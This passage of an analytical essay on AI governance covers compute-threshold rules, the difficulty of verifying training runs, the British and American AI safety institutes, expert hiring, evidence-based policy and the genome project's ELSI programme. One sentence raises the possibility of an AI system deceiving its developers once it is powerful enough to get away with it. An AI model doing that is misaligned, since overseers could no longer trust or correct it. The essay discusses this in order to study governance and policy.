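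Lawmakers sometimes passed rules before the tools needed to meet them were ready. The EU's AI Act includes requirements about detecting AI-generated media, which Reuel and colleagues say could not be met with the detection methods of the time. Watermarks, hidden signals that a model adds to its output, work better in images and sound than in text, and people may be able to remove or fake them.

Reuel and colleagues do not claim that all the tools on their list are possible, and they warn that a device for monitoring big AI developers could also be used to spy on individuals who use the same chips legitimately. Some problems, such as giving affected countries a voice in international decisions, have mostly non-technical solutions.

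### A rule about training compute

Rules that apply above a threshold of training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, are a good test of how much these tools matter. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's 2025 law on the largest AI models uses the same threshold, and the EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵.

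Compute is widely considered a poor measure of danger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) presents it as an initial filter that picks out models for closer examination. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) explains that laws use it mainly because it gives regulators an easy, though imperfect, way to identify possibly dangerous systems in advance.

Checking whether a company should have reported a training run is harder when the company doesn't cooperate. Suppose an inspector knows that a company used 20,000 chips for 100 days, and that each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. Chips in a training run spend part of their time waiting for data. If they averaged 40% of their peak, the run took about 6.9 × 10²⁵ operations and the company didn't have to report it. If they averaged 60%, it took about 1.04 × 10²⁶ and the company broke the law by not reporting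 it. The inspector can't tell which happened from the number of chips and days alone.

A regulator would have to establish at least five facts. The last column comes from Reuel and colleagues, except where the table names someone else.

| Fact to verify | How a company could mislead | What stands in the way of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Which chips it has, and where | Smuggle them or use someone else's | Nobody can reliably locate a chip after export. Timing its replies to trusted servers might work. |
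| What the chips were doing, and how hard they worked | Describe training as a climate simulation or as answering customers' questions | Cloud firms have data on usage, but a customer can add noise or use several accounts. |
| Whether several jobs were one training run | Spread the run over many small sites | Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, doubts that a regulator who found one site could always prove that it was part of a larger run. |
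| Whether the reported run produced this model | Submit the records of a smaller run | Researchers have forged the proposed proofs cheaply. |
| Whether the model on sale is the one that was in the report | Replace it after the inspection | Secure hardware could certify each answer, but this adds a lot of computation, and models change often. |

Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check the fourth fact. The company saves snapshots of the model during training, together with a record of the data and settings. An inspector later repeats parts of the training on a computer cluster that both sides trust and sees whether the results match.

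Repeating the whole training run would take as much computation as the original, so an inspector would probably check a random sample. If a company divided its run into 1,000 segments and faked 20 of them, an inspector who repeated 100 would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one fake. But inspecting a run of 10²⁶ operations this way would take 10²⁵ operations, enough to train a model that the EU considers a possible systemic risk. Training also involves some randomness, so the inspector's results might not exactly match those of an honest company.

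Even a perfect check of this kind covers only the runs a company declares. Suppose the company owns 100,000 of these chips, and inspectors confirm that 70,000 spent the 100 days on declared work. The other 30,000, at 40% of their peak, could have completed a secret run of about 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations. The regulator therefore has to account for nearly all of the company's chips, which is why Barnett and Scher put hardware monitoring near the centre of their 2025 agenda for MIRI.

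Companies can also make a model more capable by letting it do more computation each time someone uses it, and a threshold based on training computation misses this. *Beyond Training* (2026) therefore examines which controls would be feasible when people run a finished model.

### Where new experts go

Few people with advanced AI training take government jobs. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that 1.96% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into government in 2024, compared with 62.75% into industry and 31.59% into academia. The government share had risen from 0.7% in 2021, but the 2024 figure represented only nine people.

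The AI Index takes its numbers from an annual survey by the Computing Research Association (CRA), whose 2025 edition covers computing as a whole. Of the 1,515 new doctoral graduates of US universities whose jobs were known, 44 (2.9%) went to government and 935 to industry. Departments didn't know what had happened to another 578, so the true share could be somewhat different.

These figures show that governments recruit few specialists, but not how many they need. An office that tests models might manage with a hundred good engineers, and experienced people from companies may be more useful to it than new graduates. Vacancies are hard to interpret for the same reason. The job board of Britain's AI Security Institute listed eight openings, at least four of which only invited expressions of interest. A short list may mean the institute has filled its posts or has no money for more.

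Congress gets much of its advice from outside. In the policy chapter of the *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI counted 102 witnesses on AI at congressional hearings in 2025, up from five in 2017. Industry supplied 37% of the 2025 witnesses, more than any other group, and academia supplied 15%. This is close to what *Foundations for the Future* warned about, although companies would probably send witnesses even if most members of Congress were engineers.

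### The British institute

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The minister's statement, in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), limited the institute's work to serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and excluded bias and freedom of speech. The institute had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

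The AI Security Institute publishes measurements that policymakers can use. For example, it found that recent models with downloadable weights matched the hacking ability of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A minister considering restrictions on the leading companies can infer that the restrictions might delay dangerous hacking tools by only about half a year unless they also covered open models.

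The institute also recruited from both fields that the critique treats as separate. Jade Leung, who wrote her doctoral thesis with Dafoe's governance group, became its chief technology officer. Geoffrey Irving, the OpenAI safety researcher who had argued alongside Askell for hiring social scientists, became its chief scientist. In September 2026 the government made Leung the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to its AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). So at least one person who trained in governance could run technical work in a government.

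The AI Security Institute has expertise but no legal power to make companies submit their models. A minister was asked in July 2025 whether it would get that power and replied that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI where people use it (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). The institute depends on companies' goodwill, which has so far been considerable. According to a minister in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it was one of a handful of organisations that could examine Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release.

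### The American centre

The US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the British institute had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff.

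The difference shows in the institutes' work. Transformer noted that OpenAI and Anthropic, in describing the safety testing of some of their newest models, listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American one.

The centre's leadership was also unstable. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that the head of the centre's parent agency would stand in. The centre published an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in May, but by August Congress was asking why it had stopped publishing such reports. In November the Associated Press reported that officials had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared this would politicise the findings,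 while others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more money.

The centre was still doing some work. In October the private data company Scale AI published DualChem, a test of how risky AI models are in chemistry, through a partnership with the centre (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Government agencies can use the test.

### Pay, hiring rules and politics

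The rival explanation is that the experts exist but governments underpay them, drive them away or can't hire them. Scherer predicted in 2016 that agencies would lose such people to companies.

Part of the problem is simply that governments pay less than leading AI companies. In 2025 the main US federal pay scale was capped at $195,200 a year. Farquhar assumed that a safety researcher at a company cost $300,000 in 2016, and companies have raised their offers greatly since then. The British institute has advertised technical posts at up to £145,000, which is high for the civil service but low for a leading AI company.

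Regardless of pay, US federal agencies can rarely hire people who aren't citizens. In CRA's 2025 survey, 962 of the 1,499 computer science doctorates for which departments knew the graduate's residency (64%) went to students who were not US residents. Most of these graduates could not have joined a federal agency, however much they learned about policy.

Far more people with AI doctorates seem to be interested in government work than go into it. In a CSET survey, 31% said they would consider a government job, compared with 75% for academia and 68% for a large company. People who would consider a job may not take it, but 31% is far above the 2% or 3% who go into government.

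Politics affects whether experts stay in government. *Science* counted 10,109 people with doctorates in science, technology or health who left the federal government in 2025, or 14% of those employed there at the end of 2024 (quoted in beSpacific's *U.S. government has lost more than 10,000 STEM PhDs*). Most of them didn't work on AI. But CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, has lost about a third of its staff since the start of 2025, just as AI models were becoming good at hacking (Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026)). It now plans to hire more than 300 people.

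Comparing Britain with the United States is the best way to tell the two explanations apart. Both governments can draw on the same research, written mostly in English and often by the same people, and the United States has more AI companies and universities. If the split between safety and governance research had caused the staff shortage, the two countries should have suffered about equally. Instead, the British institute grew and the American one lost influence, depending on what their governments wanted. In October 2026 Britain promised its institute another £120 million (Hürriyet Daily News, *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). The Federation of American Scientists estimated that an adequate American centre would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, roughly seven to fifteen times its current funding (*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*). The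 centre's staff also need legal protection from the next change of policy, and in June 2026 a House committee approved a bill to write the centre into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

Money and politics explain less about the missing tools for monitoring AI. The British institute's budget did not produce a reliable way to check where a chip is or what it has been used for. The critique of separate fields is stronger here, because FLI's survey had included questions about monitoring AI projects in 2015, as had the report on malicious uses in 2018, but few engineers worked on them. A student looking for engineering problems in the MIRI agendas or "Concrete Problems" would not have found these questions.

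Even so, a simpler explanation for much of the delay may be that engineers started late because governments did. Before October 2023 no major government had a rule based on training compute for the tools to enforce. Shavit's proposal came out that year and the catalogue by Reuel and colleagues in July 2024. Telling these explanations apart would require a case where a government asked for a tool early, offered to pay, and found nobody who understood both the engineering and the law.

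### Waiting for evidence

Officials who can't yet measure what AI systems do still have to decide whether to regulate them. In 2025 twenty researchers, including the computer scientists Rishi Bommasani, Percy Liang and Dawn Song and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, published *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* in the journal *Science*. They argued that policy should both draw on scientific understanding and speed up the production of evidence. Governments could, for example, encourage testing before release, make companies disclose more about their safety practices, collect reports of harm, and protect outside researchers from lawsuits when they look for flaws in good faith.

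Several of the same people, along with Raji, co-wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom had commissioned. Three months after it came out, Newsom signed the law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, work out what scientists agree on.

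Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, think that demanding evidence can be a way to avoid acting. Defenders of the tobacco industry called for more research before regulation around 1965, and defenders of fossil fuels did the same around 1985. A very high standard of proof also favours risks that have already caused harm over new ones, which have not yet left evidence. Casper and his co-authors still want evidence, and they list 15 goals for regulation that would help people find and study risks. They argue that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, Britain and the United States could all do much more towards these goals.

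The two groups therefore agree on most of what governments should do first. Casper, who also co-wrote the catalogue of problems in technical AI governance, wants the kind of testing and disclosure that Bommasani and his co-authors recommend. Their emphasis differs on what governments should do while evidence is still coming in.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a type of model will cause $50 billion of harm, spread evenly over the next two years, and that banning it would cost $2 billion a year in lost benefits.

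| Policy | Expected cost over two years |
|---|---|
| Wait for proof of harm | $5 billion |
| Ban the model now | $4 billion |
| Spend $100 million on a six-month study, then ban the model only if it is dangerous | $1.65 billion |

The study is by far the best option, and waiting is the worst, even though the model is probably harmless. The study's expected cost has three parts: the $100 million, the 10% risk of $12.5 billion of harm during the six months, and the 10% chance of then having to impose a ban for the remaining year and a half.

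The result holds only if the study can detect the danger before the harm happens. That is a reasonable expectation for a model's ability to help somebody make a poison, which chemists can test, but much less reasonable for whether a system would deceive its developers once it was powerful enough to get away with it. In the second case, a government may have to choose between banning the system and risking the harm, and requiring evidence doesn't help it decide.

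Officials also have to allow the results to be published. In 2026, a US office responsible for producing this kind of evidence went months without publishing any reports on the models it tested.

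## Testing whether the technical agendas delayed governance research

To say that the technical agendas delayed governance research is to say that the field would have reached a given size earlier if MIRI's two agendas and "Concrete Problems" had included policy. For example, if the field had 100 people in 2022 but would otherwise have had 100 in 2020, the delay was two years.

Nobody can observe when governance research would have developed without the technical agendas. Researchers can observe how far it lagged behind technical research, which Dafoe put at about two years in 2018, but the agendas may not have caused that lag. If governance research could at best have kept pace with technical research, the agendas had delayed it by at most about two years by then.

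A small loss at the start can matter for years if each researcher brings in others. Suppose a field grows by 30% a year and the agendas reduced its early membership by a fraction *f*. The field would then reach any given size ln(1/(1 − *f*)) / ln(1.3) years late. Losing a tenth of the early members would delay it by about five months, a quarter by about thirteen months, and half by about two years and eight months. If jobs or money limit the field's growth, later recruits fill the empty places and the delay shrinks.

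### Four routes

Leaving policy out of an agenda could slow governance research through attention, money, recruits or legitimacy.

| Route | How the omission could cause delay | What should have happened if it did |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Researchers look for projects in published lists and overlook other questions | Questions on a list get papers sooner than questions on none |
| Money | Funders use the lists to decide what to support | Governance's share of spending falls after the technical agendas come out |
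| Recruits | Students who might have studied governance choose a listed technical problem | Governance groups attract few applicants and grow more slowly than technical ones |
| Legitimacy | People conclude that policy is not serious safety work | Technical researchers stay away from governance projects |

The prediction about money fits the record best, since strategy's share of AI safety spending halved between 2014 and 2016. But as Farquhar argued, this may have happened because non-technical work was harder to organise.

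The prediction about recruits fits poorly with 2019, when GovAI had more than 250 applicants for five summer places. There is no comparable figure for the years when the agendas were new, because students in 2015 had hardly anywhere to apply. Even a low figure would not have settled whether the agendas delayed governance research, because Flynn's advice to wait could also have kept applicants away.

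### Counting people

Farquhar estimated, in figures published by AI Impacts, that at the end of 2016 MIRI had seven research fellows and DeepMind had three or four full-time safety researchers, most of whom had just arrived. OpenAI and Google Brain had about one each, which brings the main technical groups to roughly a dozen people. Dafoe's group at Oxford had almost a dozen in May 2018, about a year and a half later. That gap is close to Dafoe's own guess of two years, but the comparison leaves out the academics with FLI grants and FHI's other strategy researchers.

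In 2022 Stephen McAleese estimated that about 300 people worked full-time on technical safety and about 100 on non-technical work, which includes governance and advocacy. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) his estimates were about 600 and 500. He also listed the organisations he had counted and the years they began, so the two fields' early growth can be compared.

| Founded by the end of | Technical organisations | Non-technical organisations |
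|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 5 | 6 |
| 2017 | 11 | 10 |
| 2019 | 13 | 17 |
| 2022 | 39 | 25 |
| 2025 | 69 | 45 |

If the agendas had severely delayed governance research, non-technical organisations should have fallen behind technical ones in the years just after the agendas came out. Instead, non-technical organisations were slightly ahead in 2019, and technical organisations moved clearly ahead only in 2021 and 2022.

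But the lists have several flaws. DeepMind appears in both columns from 2010, long before it employed anyone to work on ethics or policy. Leverhulme, AI Now and the Ada Lovelace Institute count as non-technical organisations, though much of their work is about present-day AI and owes little to the safety agendas. Without those three, the 2019 figure falls from 17 to 14, still level with the technical side. The non-technical list also includes no closed organisations, so a governance group that started in 2015 and failed in 2018 would be missing.

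McAleese's headcounts are less reliable than his founding dates. For his graphs, he assumed that each organisation had always had as many staff as when he wrote. This gives MIRI, DeepMind and OpenAI 55 technical safety workers in 2016, whereas Farquhar's estimates give them about a dozen. A reader who had been around in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people were then doing research on catastrophic risks from AI, and McAleese agreed that his figure of about 50 was too high.

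The growth between 2022 and 2025 is also doubtful. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), McAleese used a "conservative estimate" of 5 people for Leverhulme, which had 21 research fellows, because many of them also worked elsewhere. In 2025 his figure for Leverhulme was 25. Most of that increase probably came from a change in how he counted. He also estimated that the non-technical field grew about 30% a year. At that rate, a field of 500 people in 2025 would have had about 230 in 2022, more than twice as many as he had counted.

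Many of the 500 are not researchers. About a third work for advocacy groups or government offices such as the EU's AI Office. McAleese's figure for GovAI is 40 people, while GovAI reported a research team of 17. The number of researchers who label their Google Scholar profile "AI governance" rose from 45 to more than 300 between his two counts. This increase is better evidence of growth, though some of these researchers may have done the same work earlier under another name.

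Other counts differ in whom they include. AI Watch, a public database of people and organisations in AI safety, has "no firm criteria" for inclusion, and a couple of blog posts may be enough to get somebody listed. It includes office managers at safety organisations but leaves out funders, whereas McAleese's non-technical total includes 15 people at Open Philanthropy. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggested that the people working on safety at AI companies might all fit on one transatlantic flight. Her rough estimate covers only company staff, not governance researchers elsewhere.

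Errors this large would hide a delay of one or two years, though the headcounts might still reveal a delay of five. At 30% growth a year, a headcount that is wrong by a factor of two throws off the estimate of the field's progress by about two years and eight months.

### Counting papers

Papers should be easier to count than people because they have dates and authors. In December 2020 Riedel and Deibel published *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a catalogue of research on the safety of transformative AI. They divided the research into technical work and "meta safety", which covers governance, forecasting and strategy. They tried to include every formal paper that 17 organisations had produced since 2016, about 360 in total.

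Technical papers from these organisations fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020, while meta papers did not fall and meta conference papers increased. This pattern is roughly what the attention route implies would happen once governance researchers had their own agenda, which Dafoe published in 2018. But Riedel and Deibel could not explain the drop and warned against drawing strong conclusions from it. They thought the pandemic might have reduced research, and they had probably not yet found all of the 2020 papers. MIRI had also stopped publishing most of its research by then.

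Whether the total rose or fell depends on what counts as a paper. With technical papers from other organisations added, it fell only from 92 to 82. With blog posts included, it rose from 125 to 161, although the posts were selected haphazardly and a typical post contains less research than a paper.

Dating is a further problem, because Riedel and Deibel gave each article the year of its formal publication, even if it had been online earlier. For example, a decision theory paper that Soares co-wrote counts as a 2020 paper, although it had been available since at least 2017. That three-year error is longer than the whole lag that Dafoe described.

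Their rule for inclusion affects the result more than any of these details. A paper had to be motivated by the safety of transformative AI, and they excluded it if somebody would probably have written it without that concern. Work on the foundations of decision theory usually qualified, but work on the safety of self-driving cars usually did not. Under this rule, most legal scholarship on robots would be missing, so the catalogue can only help to test whether the agendas delayed research on governing very advanced AI. Even for that test, it has no useful "before" period, because its thorough coverage starts in 2016, after MIRI's first agenda.

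The catalogue also depends on the documents whose influence it might help to measure. Riedel and Deibel found many of the catalogue's papers through earlier reviews, including MIRI's first agenda, the research-priorities document and FLI's longer survey. Papers on subjects the agendas ignored were therefore somewhat less likely to be included. Larks, a forum writer, had published yearly reviews of AI alignment research since 2016 to compare charities. Riedel and Deibel used these too, so they are not an independent check on the catalogue.

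A smaller test is to check when researchers took up particular questions. FLI's 2015 survey listed both races between AI projects and the monitoring of AI development. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had already modelled such a race in 2013, and Shavit's method for checking training runs came in 2023. Two questions chosen with hindsight can't settle much, but they don't suggest that being listed in the survey determined when the work began.

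Even in technical research, listing the problems did not by itself attract enough people to work on them. Eight months after "Concrete Problems" came out, AI Impacts published Farquhar's advice that the field still needed to develop senior researchers who could take that agenda forward.

### Who cited the agendas

Citations could show whether the agendas reached the people who wrote about governance. Neither Scherer nor Tutt cited the research-priorities document, the only agenda that included a request for help from lawyers. If its questions about liability and enforcement did not attract these two, similar questions in MIRI's agenda seem unlikely to have done so.

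Dafoe's group had closer ties to the agendas. Dafoe thanked several of their authors in his own agenda, and Amodei and Steinhardt helped to write the report on malicious uses of AI. This counts against the simplest form of the legitimacy route, because some of the most respected technical researchers were willing to work on governance. It is weak evidence about the agendas' readers, such as a doctoral student who wanted to write about AI treaties in 2015 but had a supervisor who thought the subject wasn't science.

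That student also shows why citations are a poor test of delay. If the agendas persuaded someone not to study governance, there is no paper whose references we could check. Citations can show only that the agendas influenced people who studied governance anyway. With only two legal articles, one more footnote would also change the result from none in two to one in two.

### The genome project's set-aside

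The Human Genome Project, which mapped and sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003, paid for social research from the start. James Watson, who led the project at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), announced at a press conference in October 1988 that part of the project's budget would go to studying its effects on society. The resulting programme on ethical, legal and social implications became known as ELSI. Jean McEwen, who ran the programme, said it began "almost as an afterthought", according to the American genome institute (NHGRI, 2014).

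*Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) reports that the NIH first gave ELSI 3% of its genome budget and raised this to 5% in 1991. Congress made 5% the legal minimum for the NIH in 1993. The US Department of Energy, which also funded the Human Genome Project, gave ELSI 3% of its genome budget. The programme's NIH budget was $1.57 million in 1990, and the two agencies had spent about $76 million by the end of the 1999 financial year. The Department of Energy's *Ethical, Legal, and Social Issues* calls ELSI the largest bioethics programme in the world at the time. The programme still runs, and had $23.53 million in 2023 according to ELSIhub's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024).

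The funding quickly created a field of research. The NIH first asked for applications in March 1989, and by September 1991 it had funded 25 research grants and ten conferences. Scholars have since written thousands of articles and books. Dolan and colleagues credit this research with contributing to a 1996 law on health insurance, a 2008 law against genetic discrimination, passed 18 years after the programme began, and the Supreme Court's decision against patents on human genes. Dolan and Cho work at a centre that the programme funds, so they are not neutral judges, though they also describe its failures at length.

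Official reviewers were more impressed by the research than by its effect on policy.

| Year | Reviewer | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | A committee of the House of Representatives | No process existed for turning the research into policy recommendations |
| 1996 | A committee that the two agencies appointed | The programme's working group was integral to the project, but its mandate was too broad for one body, and a separate federal committee should make policy |
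| 2000 | The programme's planning and evaluation group | Grantees had written widely cited papers and a draft privacy law, but very few legal, philosophical or economic analyses |
| 2005 | Advisers to the genome institute | The programme still needed closer links with genome scientists, better ways of getting its findings to policymakers, and a wider range of researchers |

Hanna (1995), in *The Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications Program*, made the same criticism in more detail. One grantee had listed eight books and articles funded by the programme, but they appeared in academic journals and presses that few officials read. The programme had no publication that drew the findings together for officials, and its seven-person working group had no authority over policy. Hanna concluded that the programme supported academic research well but was a poor way to set a policy agenda, since only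 people who could write a grant application had a say.

Its history also shows that listing a topic can do little to get it studied. In 1990 the programme published nine topics for applicants, including philosophical questions and several that lawyers could have studied. Ten years later, reviewers found hardly any legal or philosophical analyses and suspected that the NIH's usual type of grant was part of the reason. The working group neglected another of the nine topics, commercial ownership of genetic discoveries, partly because its members thought other NIH staff were dealing with it. A dispute over gene patents then contributed to Watson's resignation. MIRI similarly left strategy to FHI and other organisations, assuming they were dealing with it.

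Guaranteed money didn't bring ELSI research complete respect either. Some genome scientists doubted from the start that studying the consequences was a good use of the project's money, and the reviewers in 2000 still found researchers who were indifferent or hostile to ELSI. So a lack of respect could have slowed AI governance research even if every agenda had included policy.

Applying the genome rule to AI safety budgets would not have helped AI governance. Five percent of Farquhar's total for 2016 would have been $328,000, about a fifth of what strategy research already received. The genome programme was large because its share came from the project developing the technology. For comparison, 5% of the $500 million Google paid for DeepMind would have been $25 million, nearly four times what the field spent on AI safety in 2016.

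The comparison cannot separate the effects of the four routes, because Watson's decision gave social research a list of topics, money, jobs and a famous supporter at about the same time. It also has no control group. Dolan and colleagues write that, apart from some narrow studies, almost no literature on the social effects of new technologies existed before the programme. But Hanna describes a government adviser who told a congressional committee in 1989 that 17 reports on gene therapy already existed and there was little need for another. Congress's own research office and the National Academy of Sciences had also studied genetic testing before the programme made its first grant. Some research on the genome project's consequences would therefore have happened without the set-aside, but nobody knows how much.
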